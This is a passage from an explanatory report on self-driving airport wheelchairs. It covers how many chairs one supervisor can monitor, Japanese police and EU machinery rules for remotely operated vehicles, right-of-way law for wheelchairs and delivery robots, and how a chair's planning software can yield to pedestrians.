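The Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) address these failures in a permit standard for trials of pavement robots in their prefecture in southern Japan. A remotely monitored robot must stop safely by itself when the communication delay exceeds a set limit, and the trial plan must explain how the team will then move it somewhere safe. Because a robot can lose its connection in an unsafe place, the standard normally calls for a safety attendant, except where a stopped robot would always be safe.

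A network failure can also stop every chair in a terminal at once. Staff then have to reach several stranded riders without the fleet software to show them where the chairs are. The operator should switch off the network during a trial and time how long staff take to recover all the chairs.

### How many devices one person can watch

If an operator looks at N screens in turn, for s seconds each, a new problem waits on average for:

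s(N − 1)²/(2N) seconds

before the operator looks at the right screen. With ten chairs and 2 seconds per screen, the average wait is about 8 seconds, in which a chair travels 8 metres. Nobody can supervise ten chairs closely in this way.

The alternative is for the chairs to call for help. The limit then depends on how often two calls overlap. If each chair needs help for a fraction p of its running time, the chance that at least one other chair already needs help when a call comes in is roughly:

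1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)

If each chair needs three minutes of help every two hours, it needs help 2.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.025). The chance that a call from one chair overlaps with a call from another is then about 7 per cent with four chairs, 20 per cent with ten and 38 per cent with twenty. This assumes that the calls are unrelated, but a crowd at one gate or a network fault may stop several chairs together.

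Services have published little data that could test these estimates. A spokesman for Envoy Air, the American Airlines subsidiary that helps run the Miami and Los Angeles services, told AARP that a representative monitors the chairs and passengers as they move about, but didn't say how many chairs each representative monitors. WHILL's figure of 37 chairs at Haneda is for the whole fleet, not for each supervisor.

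Trials in Aomi, a waterfront district of Tokyo, may eventually provide better evidence. *Autonomous Mobility for Everyday Life*, a project page from the Japanese public research institute AIST, describes a trial period from October 2025 to March 2026. Businesses and researchers applied to run 16 remotely operated small vehicles and six four-legged robots on public roads. The small vehicles received approval starting in October, but the legged robots were not approved to run without physical barriers because they had no legal classification as vehicles.

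In the financial year that began in April 2025, the project also started trials in which people monitored several small vehicles at close range. Close-range supervisors can normally see the vehicles directly, which gives them a better view than a camera would. AIST lists full remote monitoring as a future aim. The applications cover 16 vehicles in total, but this doesn't show that one person can supervise all 16. The project has not published a ratio of supervisors to vehicles or a count of interventions.

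The Kagoshima police take a cautious approach to remote operation that would also suit an airport. Before one person may run several robots remotely, each robot must have run safely at the same site with its own operator. The team then normally adds one robot at a time and applies for a new permit at each step. The operator must be able to monitor all the robots' surroundings at once by video and sound.

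The Kagoshima standard also covers cases where the operator takes manual control of one robot and can no longer watch the others. The plan may have the other robots stop automatically or have a second operator take them over quickly. Stopping them is simple, but in an airport one stuck chair would then leave several riders waiting. A second trained person nearby would be better, even if that person normally does other work.

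An airport could start with one supervisor per chair and record every call for help, how long it lasted and whether another chair was waiting. It could then calculate its own value of p from these records and assign more chairs to each supervisor until the waits became too long.

### Japan's rules for remotely operated small vehicles

Japan has had a legal category for these devices since 1 April 2023, when an amendment to its Road Traffic Act took effect. The government designed the category mainly for delivery robots, but the economy ministry's slides also list unoccupied, self-driving electric wheelchairs, so an empty chair returning along a pavement can qualify. In 2021, ZMP had listed this return trip as a regulatory hurdle for the RakuRo.

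The rules apply on roads, including pavements, so they probably don't govern a chair that stays inside a terminal. They are still a useful model for one. The ministry's summary gives these limits for the vehicle:

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Top speed | Unable to exceed 6 km/h |
| Length | Up to 120 cm |
| Width | Up to 70 cm |
| Height | Up to 120 cm, not counting sensors or a head support |
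| Motor | Electric |
| Exterior | No sharp projections that could hurt pedestrians |

The vehicle must also have an emergency stop button that people can easily press from the front and from behind. The button must contrast in colour with its surroundings and stop the motor immediately. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police (2023) explain that officers may need the button when a vehicle has lost its connection and is out of control. The button also protects a person who is using the vehicle directly if the remote control switches on by accident.

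Under guidance to officers from the Shimane Prefectural Police (2024), in western Japan, a vehicle counts as remotely operated only if a remote operator can drive it forwards and backwards, change its speed and turn it, as well as pause it. Automatic braking and avoidance may assist the operator, but a vehicle doesn't qualify if software makes every movement and nobody can take control from a distance. An airport chair with only a remote stop would therefore need a different control system before it could return empty along a Japanese pavement under these rules.

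This requirement makes sense outdoors, where stopping can be dangerous. The Shimane guidance gives the example of a vehicle that stops partway across a road. Police may tell the operator to finish the crossing or turn back, which is possible only if the operator can drive the vehicle.

The company must notify the prefectural authorities at least a week before it starts. The notice gives the exact area of operation, the control room's location and contact details, the staffing and equipment, and the position of the stop button. One notice covers continued use of the same area. Police check what a vehicle does when its connection is slow or lost and how many vehicles one person may control, though the guidance sets no maximum.

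Notification is not a safety approval. During a public consultation in 2022, someone objected that a company could submit specifications it had written itself, which would not guarantee that the vehicle was safe. The National Police Agency replied that the documents are meant to tell police what kind of vehicle to expect, not to let them examine its safety. A certificate from an industry body is acceptable, and a manufacturer's specification can be too. A buyer should therefore ask for test results as well as proof of notification.

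Once the vehicle is on the road, police officers may stop or move it to prevent danger. They can also give the operator instructions by phone or through the vehicle's audio equipment. If the company breaks the rules, the prefecture's public safety commission can suspend its remote operation until the company fixes the problem. Authorities can inspect the control room and ask for communication logs and staff rosters.

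The vehicle must give way when it would obstruct a pedestrian. The Shimane guidance gives examples, such as stopping or slowing when the vehicle passes someone on a narrow pavement. It also lets officers intervene if a vehicle uses sounds or lights to make pedestrians move aside. WHILL's airport chair plays a spoken message asking people to move, so the company might have to turn that message off when the chair travels empty on a pavement.

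Some of the police examples concern the remote operator's attention. Officers can intervene if an operator is holding a phone to make a call, watching unrelated video or listening to music that masks important sounds. An airport could ban the same distractions in its control room at almost no cost.

### Japan's rules when a rider is aboard

The rules depend on who controls the chair, not simply on whether anybody is sitting in it:

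| Who controls the chair on a pavement | How the police guidance treats it | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rider steers | The rider is a pedestrian | No |
| A helper within about 1 to 2 metres operates it | The helper is a pedestrian | No |
| A remote operator, with the chair empty | Remotely operated small vehicle | Yes |
| A remote operator, with a passenger aboard | Remotely operated small vehicle | Yes |
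| Software alone, with nobody able to steer remotely | Not remote operation | Outside the notice system |

The chair's legal status can therefore change during one trip. While the rider steers, the rider is a pedestrian and the special duty to give way to pedestrians doesn't apply. That duty applies when the rider gets off and a remote operator sends the chair back.

If the company wants to carry passengers under remote operation, it must say so in its notice, and police check how the seat keeps passengers from falling out. The Kagoshima trial standard also requires that the operator be able to talk with the passenger and people around the vehicle if no staff are nearby.

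The rules are least clear for a rider who taps a destination and then cannot steer. The Kagoshima notice treats riders as pedestrians when they operate the vehicle themselves, and choosing a destination probably does not count as operating it. If a remote operator can also drive the chair, the company could notify the authorities and carry the rider as a passenger. If nobody can drive it remotely, neither set of rules clearly fits. The Kagoshima trial standard may not help either, because it has provisions for passengers but excludes "ride-on mobility support robots". A company planning such a service should get an answer from the local police before it carries anyone.

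### The EU's requirements for supervision

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that can perform all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A wheelchair that drives and brakes by itself seems to fit this definition.

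Wheelchairs and medical devices aren't on the regulation's list of exclusions. Many powered wheelchairs are medical devices in the EU, and the EU's medical-device law requires a device that is also machinery to meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than its own. The supervision rules therefore probably cover a robotic wheelchair, but the manufacturer should confirm which requirements it has applied. Sellers can keep supplying chairs that entered the market under the old machinery law before the regulation's start date.

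Where supervision is relevant, the supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and an alert when a dangerous situation arises or is about to. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. Supervision does not have to be continuous, and the regulation does not specify how many machines one person may supervise.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, whereas Japan requires that an operator be able to steer the vehicle more generally. A manufacturer selling in both Japan and the European Union may need a separate remote-driving mode, which is covered by other EU rules. A machine under remote control must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a specified time. Each control unit must also clearly show which machine it controls, which helps prevent an operator with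 a large fleet from stopping the wrong chair.

The regulation also allows the supervisor to send commands only when the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting a chair, because the operator needs to know that nobody is lying in front of it. Read literally, the rule would also block a remote stop when the camera has failed, which would be strange, so a manufacturer should ask the certifying body how to interpret it.

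The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it is following a supervisor's order. Unless it runs in an enclosed area, it must also detect people, animals and other obstacles that create a risk.

The rules for systems that use artificial intelligence are still changing. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, gives cameras that detect people as an example of equipment that could fall under both the machinery regulation and the EU's AI law. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, a 2026 amendment aims to align the two laws and leaves the machinery regulation's start date at 20 January 2027.

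### When a stopped chair is itself a hazard

On a ramp, a stopped chair needs a brake that holds without power. Gravity pulls a 140 kg chair and rider down a 1 in 20 slope with a force of about 69 newtons, similar to the weight of a 7 kg suitcase. If the brake fails, or somebody releases it to push the chair and then lets go, the chair could, ignoring friction, reach 2.2 m/s within 5 metres, more than twice its normal top speed. Staff should practise releasing the brake on the steepest part of the route with a heavy load in the seat.

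A stopped chair can obstruct an evacuation route. In the middle of a 2.3-metre passage, a chair 65 centimetres wide leaves about 82 centimetres on each side, barely enough for another wheelchair. A chair in a doorway could also prevent a fire door from closing.

A fire alone can strand robotic wheelchairs and their riders in the path of people trying to leave. If the power fails and the network goes down, every chair that stops on losing its connection will stop wherever it is. A chair that still works may not get out of the way, because people hurrying past keep entering its protective zone. Its rider may be unable to walk to an exit.

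One solution is to mark places on the map where a chair must not wait, such as ramps, doorways and the ends of escalators. If the connection fails there, the chair continues slowly to the next safe place. A 6-metre ramp takes about 12 seconds at 0.5 m/s. The emergency stop button and automatic obstacle braking must still stop the chair immediately in these places, since waiting there is safer than hitting somebody.

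The operator should also connect the chairs to the building's fire alarm, so that empty ones can pull over before the corridors fill. Riders in occupied chairs still have to get out, so the evacuation plan should name the staff who will go to each one. Those staff need to know how to release the chair's brake and push it by hand.

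## Who has right of way, and why braking is not yielding

Stopping prevents a collision, but it doesn't settle who should go first when a wheelchair and a pedestrian are heading for the same spot. If the wheelchair steers itself, who legally has right of way can depend on whether someone is riding in it and how much control the rider has.

### Wheelchair users and delivery robots

Many laws treat a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.04.400 Pedestrian* counts anyone on foot or using a wheelchair or power wheelchair as a pedestrian. California's definition, in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), includes a person "operating a self-propelled wheelchair" who can't otherwise get about on foot because of a disability. The reasoning is that the chair replaces walking, so its user should have the same claim to the pavement as anyone else.

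Pedestrian status doesn't always bring equal priority. In Britain, the Highway Code's *Rules for users of powered wheelchairs and mobility scooters (36 to 46)* advises people in powered chairs to follow the rules for pedestrians on the pavement, but to give pedestrians priority. The government's guidance, *Using mobility scooters and powered wheelchairs*, more firmly says they "must make way for other people". California counts riders of certain electric mobility devices as pedestrians but requires them to yield to everyone on foot, according to FindLaw's text of section 21281.5.

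Delivery robots, which several US states call personal delivery devices, usually have to yield. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 46.75 RCW Personal Delivery Devices* (2023) defines one as an automated device that mainly transports property on pavements and crossings, weighs less than 120 pounds (54 kg) without its load and travels at no more than 6 mph. The legislature's *RCW 46.61.261 Sidewalks, crosswalks* requires it to yield to pedestrians and bicycles.

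Florida gives delivery robots the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but under the Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024), they must yield to pedestrians and not "unreasonably interfere" with them. The Arizona State Legislature's *28-1224. Operation requirements* has a similar rule and adds that a robot must yield to other traffic or not obstruct its right of way. In either state, a robot that stops in the middle of a narrow pavement could break the law without touching anyone.

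FindLaw's *Georgia Code Title 40. Motor Vehicles and Traffic § 40-6-321* (2024) requires a delivery robot to yield to "persons traveling on foot", and to make a sound within six feet of a person on foot or in a wheelchair. Read literally, this gives a wheelchair user the warning but not the right of way. The legislators probably didn't intend this gap, and definitions elsewhere in Georgia's code may close it, but an engineer who relies on this wording alone could program a robot that doesn't yield to wheelchair users.

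The warning also leaves people little time to react. A person walking at 1.4 m/s and a robot approaching head-on at 0.98 m/s meet less than 0.8 seconds after they come within six feet of each other. In Japan, by contrast, police can object to a sound meant to make people move.

### Where a self-driving chair with a rider falls

Washington's legislature defined power wheelchairs in 2003, long before airports had self-driving ones. A robotic chair with a rider isn't a personal delivery device, because it mainly carries people. Many chairs would also be too heavy to qualify, as a 60 kg chair weighs 132 pounds. Florida has a second class of robot, the mobile carrier, which can travel within 25 feet of its owner but may not transport people.

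The rider's status in Washington may therefore depend on whether the rider operates the chair. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 46.04.415 Power wheelchair* defines a power wheelchair as a mobility aid for people with mobility impairments that is "operated by such an individual". An airport rider taps a gate number and can pause the chair but can't steer it.

If that counts as operating the chair, the rider is a pedestrian. Delivery robots must then yield to the rider, and the pavement rule gives neither the rider nor a person on foot priority over the other.

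A self-driving wheelchair may not legally be a power wheelchair. Washington State law defines a vehicle as a device that can carry people or property on a public highway, but excludes power wheelchairs. A chair outside that exclusion could be a vehicle, and the driver of a vehicle on a pavement must yield to pedestrians, bicycles and personal delivery devices. A chair carrying someone who can't walk far would then have to yield to a delivery robot. It is also unclear who the chair's driver would be.

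A court would probably try to avoid that result. It could do so because the definition of a pedestrian covers a person "using" a wheelchair, and someone who can't steer is still using the chair. But a company can't be sure in advance that a court will read the definition this way, and California's definition raises the same question with the word "operating". Japan's rules are clearer for chairs that a remote operator can drive. These must yield even with a passenger aboard.

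These street and pavement laws probably don't apply inside a terminal, so the operator has to choose a right-of-way rule and should write it down before asking a supplier to follow it.

### Should a machine always yield?

The simplest rule is that machines always yield to people. Pedestrians then don't need to know what a robot is carrying or whether its trip is urgent. The rule also places the burden on the company that introduced the machine rather than the people who were already using the space. It suits an empty chair returning to its station, because a delay matters little unless another passenger is waiting for the chair.

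By default, robots are usually expected to always give priority to humans, except when crossing a road as pedestrians do. This rule is harder to defend when the robot carries a passenger. Bern Grush, who writes about rules for robots in public places, calls it inadequate in the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025). He gives the example of an automated wheelchair in an airport whose passenger can't control where it goes. He argues that such chairs should have rights equivalent to those of today's wheelchairs, and that disabled people should not bear additional burdens because of robots. His other examples include a robot rushing medical supplies to a cardiac patient and a robotic guide dog.

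Always yielding could cost the rider a lot of time. Suppose a chair 1 metre long has to cross a stream of walkers 3 metres wide. At 0.98 m/s it needs a gap of about 4.1 seconds. If people pass at random and nobody makes room, the earlier formula for clear periods gives these average times to get across:

| People passing | Average time to get across |
|---|---|
| One every two seconds | 13 seconds |
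| One a second | about 1 minute |
| Two a second | nearly 30 minutes |

Someone steering an ordinary wheelchair would edge forward and catch someone's eye rather than wait half an hour, and pedestrians would let them through. Equal rights would mean that a robotic chair may do something similar for its rider.

One difficulty with Grush's proposal is that equality with ordinary wheelchairs gives different results in different countries. In Britain, people in powered chairs already have to make way, so a robotic chair would too. Pedestrians also need to recognise which machines have priority, and Grush warns that a logistics company might exaggerate the urgency of its robots' cargo. That problem is smaller for wheelchairs because people can usually see the rider, although an empty chair with a high back may look occupied from behind. Grush also argues about fairness without testing how people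 would respond to a robot with priority.

In practice, the two positions require much the same ability. A considerate person in an ordinary wheelchair slows down for a toddler or someone on crutches, even where the law doesn't require it. A robotic chair with the same rights should be able to do the same, so it must notice when someone is about to cross and respond early. A reasonable policy for an airport is that empty chairs yield to everybody, while occupied chairs take turns as an ordinary wheelchair user would and yield to children and people who have difficulty moving.

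### What pedestrians and passengers expect

People may step aside for a machine even if they have right of way. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, University of Waterloo, Canada, 2021) surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping centre or airport. The researchers asked 57 of them to imagine being pedestrians and 59 to imagine being passengers, then showed them sketches of nine encounters.

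In one sketch, the cart is behind a pedestrian who has other people on the left and a row of pylons on the right. Most participants in the pedestrian role chose to move out of the cart's way, usually to the right. Those in the passenger role strongly preferred that the cart stay behind the pedestrian.

When pedestrians explained why they moved, they mentioned feeling uncomfortable or anxious about being followed seven times, letting a faster vehicle overtake seven times, and the risk of being hit six times. They said only twice that the cart had the right of way. The passengers most often called waiting the safest option, and they said 11 times that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way.

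The survey suggests that some people step aside for a chair because they are nervous and want it to pass. An operator watching them could easily conclude that they are happy to let it go first. Complaints alone might not reveal their nervousness, because someone who has moved out of the way has already dealt with the problem.

When a cart approached a pedestrian's path at a right angle, participants rated it safer for the cart to slow down or stop than to swerve. When the cart was behind a group moving in the same direction, they felt safer if it followed the group than if it asked the group to make way. Passengers also trusted the cart less when it asked. This is a reason to be cautious about spoken requests like the one WHILL's chair makes after it stops.

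The survey can't show how often people would step aside for a wheelchair. The cart's top speed was 9.5 mph, more than four times that of WHILL's airport chair, and Golchoubian and colleagues acknowledge that overhead sketches convey speed and size poorly. A wheelchair moving at 2.2 mph would probably be less alarming, and it would rarely come up behind anyone but slow walkers.

### A crossing, moment by moment

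In the earlier example, a woman with a suitcase is crossing a concourse as a chair approaches from her left. She walks at 1.4 m/s, the chair moves at 0.98 m/s, and their paths cross at a right angle. She is 2.8 metres from the crossing point and will reach it in 2.0 seconds. The front of the chair is 2.2 metres from it and will get there in about 2.2 seconds.

The woman with the suitcase will reach the point where their paths cross only a quarter of a second before the wheelchair. If both keep going, the chair will reach her path before she and her suitcase are completely out of its way, so one of them has to change speed or direction.

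The chair in this example has the same protective zone as before, 1 metre long and extending 40 centimetres to each side of its centre line. The woman is approaching from the side, so she doesn't enter the zone for 1.7 seconds. Extending the zone further forward wouldn't help. The table compares this chair with one that predicts the crossing and immediately starts slowing to 0.6 m/s. Both have a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and brake at 1 m/s².

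| Time | Woman's distance from meeting point | Chair that reacts only inside its zone | Chair that slows early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.8 m | 2.2 m away at 0.98 m/s | 2.2 m away at 0.98 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 1.4 m | 1.2 m away at 0.98 m/s | 1.4 m away at 0.60 m/s |
| 1.7 s | 0.4 m | 0.5 m away at 0.98 m/s | 1.0 m away at 0.60 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | 0.24 m away at 0.98 m/s | 0.8 m away at 0.60 m/s |

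When the woman reaches the middle of the first chair's path, the chair is 24 centimetres from her and still moving at full speed because its brake is just beginning to act. The front of the chair crosses her walking line about 0.3 seconds later, at roughly 0.7 m/s. By then the centre of her body is about 6 centimetres past the side of the chair, so the chair could still clip her trailing leg or suitcase.

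Most people wouldn't let the chair get that close. At 1.0 second, the woman sees it 1.2 metres from the meeting point, showing no sign of slowing, and has to guess whether it will stop. If she guesses that it won't and waits 70 centimetres from its centre line, she stays outside the protective zone and the chair drives past. It goes first, even though she would have arrived before it, because this kind of brake gives priority only to people who are willing to walk in front of the chair.

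The second chair finishes slowing after about 0.7 seconds, while the woman is still 1.8 metres from the meeting point. It reaches her path at about 3.4 seconds, when she is nearly 2 metres past that point. This chair has yielded because she can keep walking at the same speed.

Slowing early also delays the rider less. The second chair loses a little over a second, while the first loses about 2.3 seconds if it stops completely and waits until its zone has been clear for two seconds, as MiR's robots do.

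To slow early, the chair has to predict where people are going, and developers are still working on this for wheelchairs. *Feasibility of Embodied Dynamics Based Bayesian Learning for Continuous Pursuit Motion Control* (2025) says that autonomous wheelchairs have obstacle avoidance, but that choosing a suitable distance from pedestrians remains a challenge. In experiments with nobody in the seat, the prototype in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) could respond to a person hailing it and follow someone. Its developers list reasoning about passers-by's intentions and adjusting speed for pedestrians as future work. These papers don't establish what commercial suppliers have built.

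A legal duty to yield doesn't make a robot able to yield. When Washington's governor signed a law in 2019 requiring delivery robots to yield, a Starship Technologies robot took part in a demonstration outside the state capitol. The Northwest News Network reported that it slowed to a stop when people got very close, which could have been ordinary obstacle braking. One demonstration doesn't show what the robot could do on a pavement, and Starship may have improved it since.

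### Stand-offs and blocked passages

If the woman in the example stops 35 centimetres from the chair's centre line instead of 70, she is inside the protective zone, so the chair stops. It stays stopped until she leaves the zone, but she is waiting for it to pass. Only she can end the stand-off, by walking on or stepping back.

When two people stop for each other, they usually settle who goes first with a glance or a gesture. Grush points out that robots lack these ways of communicating. A chair that restarts after a fixed delay without checking whether the pedestrian has moved would be dangerous. If the chair instead asks the pedestrian to move, it gives itself priority over someone who had stopped out of politeness.

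A chair that stops late to avoid one person can also block others, for example by standing across a doorway. Japanese police guidance treats some stationary vehicles as failing to yield. The Shimane guidance gives the example of a remotely operated vehicle that obstructs pedestrians by stopping on a pavement or crossing to let a passenger on or off. Officers can tell the operator to stop where the vehicle won't be in the way. If the pavement is too narrow for people to get past, they can have the operator move it.

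More capable software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot planning its path among moving people calculates that every way forward is unsafe. It then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even where a person could have walked through.

One cause is uncertainty about where people will go. Suppose three people are walking towards a chair in a passage 4 metres wide, and each takes up half a metre. If the software allows for each person to drift sideways at up to 0.3 m/s in either direction, then after two seconds it has to keep the chair out of a strip 1.7 metres wide for each of them. Side by side, the three strips total 5.1 metres, wider than the passage.

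Better predictions would shrink the strips, but Trautman and Krause argue that the robot can freeze even if it predicts each person's path perfectly. Three people evenly spaced across the same passage leave four gaps of about 62 centimetres, all too narrow for a chair 66 centimetres wide. A person pushing a trolley of that width would keep going, because somebody would move over by a few centimetres. Software that treats the walkers' paths as fixed doesn't account for this movement, so it finds no way through.

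The opposite mistake is to assume that people will always make room. A chair designed on that assumption will get through more crowds, but it may endanger anyone who doesn't see it or can't move. A device needs planning software and signals to negotiate space with pedestrians without forcing them aside, because braking alone can't do this.

### Who bears the cost

A sighted adult who has to guess what the chair will do can at least watch it. A blind person can't see whether it is slowing, and an electric chair on a smooth floor may be hard to hear in a noisy terminal. They can tell from a beep that something is nearby, but not whether it will stop. In the crossing example, a blind pedestrian might keep walking, and the chair would come within 24 centimetres of them before its brake began to act. One who heard the chair might stop to be safe, then have no way of knowing when it had gone past.

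The Highway Code asks people in powered chairs to show particular consideration for those with a hearing or visual impairment, who may not know the chair is there. It also says that users may need to slow down for people who can't move out of the way quickly enough.

That second group can need several times as long to step aside. A person standing in the middle of the path of a chair 66 centimetres wide has to move about 58 centimetres sideways to get clear. An adult who sidesteps at 1 m/s does this in 0.6 seconds. Someone with a walking frame who manages 0.3 m/s needs 1.9 seconds, and the chair travels 1.9 metres in that time. They would have to start moving while the chair was at least 1.9 metres away, but its brake would respond to them only in the last metre.

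A chair can also disturb slow walkers by following them. Behind somebody walking at 0.6 m/s, the example chair would catch up, stop when the person entered its protective zone, wait two seconds and set off again, repeating this about every eight seconds. The chair never touches the person, but they can hear it starting and stopping behind them. In the Waterloo survey, participants were more concerned about a cart approaching from behind than from the front or side.

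Other wheelchair users can't sidestep. They have to turn and drive or push themselves clear, which takes space as well as time. When a robotic wheelchair meets an ordinary one in a corridor, the person in the ordinary chair may therefore have to do all the manoeuvring, even though both people need help with walking.

Children are less predictable than adults and may not understand that the chair might not detect them. Their presence was the most common general concern in the Waterloo survey. When Golchoubian and colleagues showed participants an encounter with a child, the participants rated a complete stop as safer and more intelligent than steering around the child. The researchers suggest a full stop for a child who is running about. To do this, a chair must either distinguish a child from a suitcase of the same height or treat every low object as a possible child.

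Drivers already have to make distinctions like these. The Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *WATCHING OUT FOR PEDESTRIANS* (2023) tells them to stop or slow down for an unattended child, a disabled person in a wheelchair, somebody with a white or yellow cane or a guide dog, or an older person who walks with difficulty. The driver, who has more control over the danger, has to adjust to the pedestrian. With a chair that only brakes for obstacles, pedestrians have to adjust instead, and a frail person has to react just as a fit one would.

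### Can't people simply adapt?

Who yields may seem to matter little at walking pace, since pedestrians avoid one another all day and a chair moving at 2.2 mph gives them plenty of time. Somebody who notices it 10 metres away has about ten seconds before it arrives if they stand still, or about four if they walk towards it. Changing course by half a metre takes little effort, and a chair that had to avoid causing even that could hardly move through a busy terminal.

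This is a good argument about most pedestrians. People on foot also make each other change course, and we don't usually call that a safety failure. But two walkers usually both adjust, and when one is looking at a phone or carrying a child, the other can do more. A chair that follows a fixed route and reacts only to objects in its protective zone leaves nearly all the adjusting to pedestrians, including those who can't adjust.

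Even if such people are a small proportion of pedestrians, a fleet of chairs will meet many of them. For example, if the 37 chairs at Haneda each make nine trips a day, return empty, and pass 30 people in each direction, they have about 20,000 encounters a day. If one person in 50 can't see the chair or get out of its way quickly, about 400 of these encounters involve such a person. Most of those would end without contact, because the paths wouldn't cross or the brake would work. The proportion of such people could well be higher near an assistance desk, where many people have difficulty walking.

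Pedestrians also find it harder to adapt as the space fills up. In an empty concourse they can move aside in either direction, but in a queue or beside a wall they may have nowhere to go, and stepping out of one chair's path may put them in someone else's.

To find out who adapts to whom, an operator can watch a busy crossing for an hour and record whether the robotic wheelchair or the pedestrian changes speed or direction first. The observer should count people with canes, walking frames, wheelchairs or small children separately, because an average over all pedestrians would hide how often those who find it hardest to step aside have to do so.

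## Making a device yield to people

To yield, a chair has to start slowing two or three seconds before its path crosses a pedestrian's, while the pedestrian is still outside the chair's protective zone. Its software must therefore recognise people, track them, predict where they are going and choose whether to wait or go first. The chair then has to make that choice obvious to the pedestrian, and an error at any step carries over to the next.

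### Telling people from objects

Devices usually detect people by running camera images through a neural network trained to recognise them. *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (Leblebicioğlu, Özgül and Padır, 2026) describes a wheelchair at Northeastern University in Boston that does this with two front cameras, which record depth as well as colour. The network draws a box around each person in the colour image, and the depth readings inside the box give the person's distance. When the researchers checked these positions with a tape measure, the error was usually within 10 centimetres and at most 18.

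Part of the error comes from the box, which also contains some background. The wall behind somebody's shoulder can make them seem further away, and a bag held in front can make them seem closer. The failure is more serious when the network misses someone altogether, perhaps because a luggage trolley hides most of their body. Obstacle braking may still stop the chair, but the chair can't yield to a person it hasn't recognised.

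The Northeastern cameras cover 45 degrees to each side of straight ahead. In the earlier crossing example, the woman with the suitcase starts about 52 degrees to one side. These cameras would first detect her 1.4 seconds later, when the chair was 0.8 metres from her path. That would leave barely enough room to stop and be much too late to yield. Buyers should ask how far to each side a chair can detect people, as well as how far ahead.

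The network's only label is "person", so it can't single out children or people with canes for priority.

### Tracking and predicting

Tracking links the detections of each person over time to estimate that person's speed and direction. It commonly uses the same cycle of prediction and correction as localisation. In a typical failure, two people cross in front of the chair and the software swaps their tracks. The software can also lose someone who walks behind a pillar, so it should keep their track for a few seconds after the last detection.

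Small errors in measuring a pedestrian's position can become large errors in predicting it. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's speed from two positions measured half a second apart, each off by 10 centimetres in opposite directions. The estimated speed is wrong by 0.4 m/s, and a prediction 2.5 seconds ahead is wrong by about a metre. Averaging over more images reduces the error, but the software then takes longer to detect that someone has stopped.

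The simplest prediction assumes that people keep walking as they are:

future position = current position + velocity × time

This often works for a second or two in an open concourse, but it fails when someone stops to read a departure board or turns towards a shop.

A device can yield to people better if its software knows where they might be going. *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) describes a robotic wheelchair called Vulcan that divides its map into corridors and the places they connect. Someone in a corridor is probably heading for one end or the other, so the software has only a few possibilities to compare. In a large open hall, it has much less information about where someone is heading.

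Both methods can still fail to account for how people react to the chair. A planner can instead predict how pedestrians would respond to each movement the chair could make, then choose a movement based on those predictions. SICNav, a crowd planner listed by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025), takes this approach. It can find a path through places where people would make room, but it depends on a model of how much room they will make.

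### How a planner chooses who goes first

Many planners compare possible movements by giving each one a cost and choosing the lowest. A simple cost for a wheelchair could be:

J = T + 5C + 0.5D + wP

T measures progress by the seconds the chair loses. C, the clearance term, is how many metres the gap to the pedestrian falls short of half a metre. D measures the rider's discomfort by the braking in m/s². P is the number of seconds the pedestrian loses, and w is the priority weight. The numbers in this formula are illustrative, and a real planner would need tuning.

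Suppose a man is walking at 1.4 m/s across the route of a chair moving at 2.2 mph (0.98 m/s). He is 3.7 metres from the point where their paths cross, and the front of the chair is 1.8 metres from it. The chair would get there first, but it is a metre long and would still be in his way when he arrived.

If the chair goes first, the man has to delay by about 1.2 seconds to pass 30 centimetres behind it. If it waits, it slows to about 0.15 m/s, stays half a metre from him and loses 2.3 seconds. With the braking and reaction time used earlier, the costs are:

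| Priority weight w | Cost of going first | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | Chair goes first |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | Chair goes first |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.8 | Chair waits |

The result changes at a weight of 1.5. An operator could set the weight to 1 for most adults when the chair is occupied, and to 3 for children, people who have difficulty moving, and anyone who meets an empty chair.

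However, a weight doesn't guarantee priority. If going first would delay the man by only 0.3 seconds, the chair would go first even with a weight of 3. An operator who wants a firm rule should have the planner reject every movement that forces a protected person to slow down, however poorly the alternatives score.

The planner also has about 0.3 seconds to choose before the chair is too close to stop half a metre short of the man's path. He will then still be about 3.3 metres from the crossing point, well outside the protective zone.

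### Allowing for wrong predictions

The cost of going first assumes that the man notices the chair and slows down. If he is looking at his phone, the chair has to brake in front of him or may hit him. Suppose the planner gives that outcome a cost of 20, and the probability that he keeps walking is q. With a priority weight of 1, the expected cost of going first is:

2.2(1 − q) + 20q

Going ahead is better than waiting only if q is below about 3 per cent. The chair should therefore wait unless it has strong evidence that he will let it pass, such as a clear change in his speed. Waiting needlessly delays the rider by a couple of seconds, whereas going ahead when he does not yield could injure someone.

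The calculation also requires accurate probabilities. Software that is wrong one time in ten but reports 99 per cent confidence would send the chair ahead when it ought to wait. Testers can check the probabilities by grouping predictions by confidence and counting how many in each group came true.

### SAATT Nav

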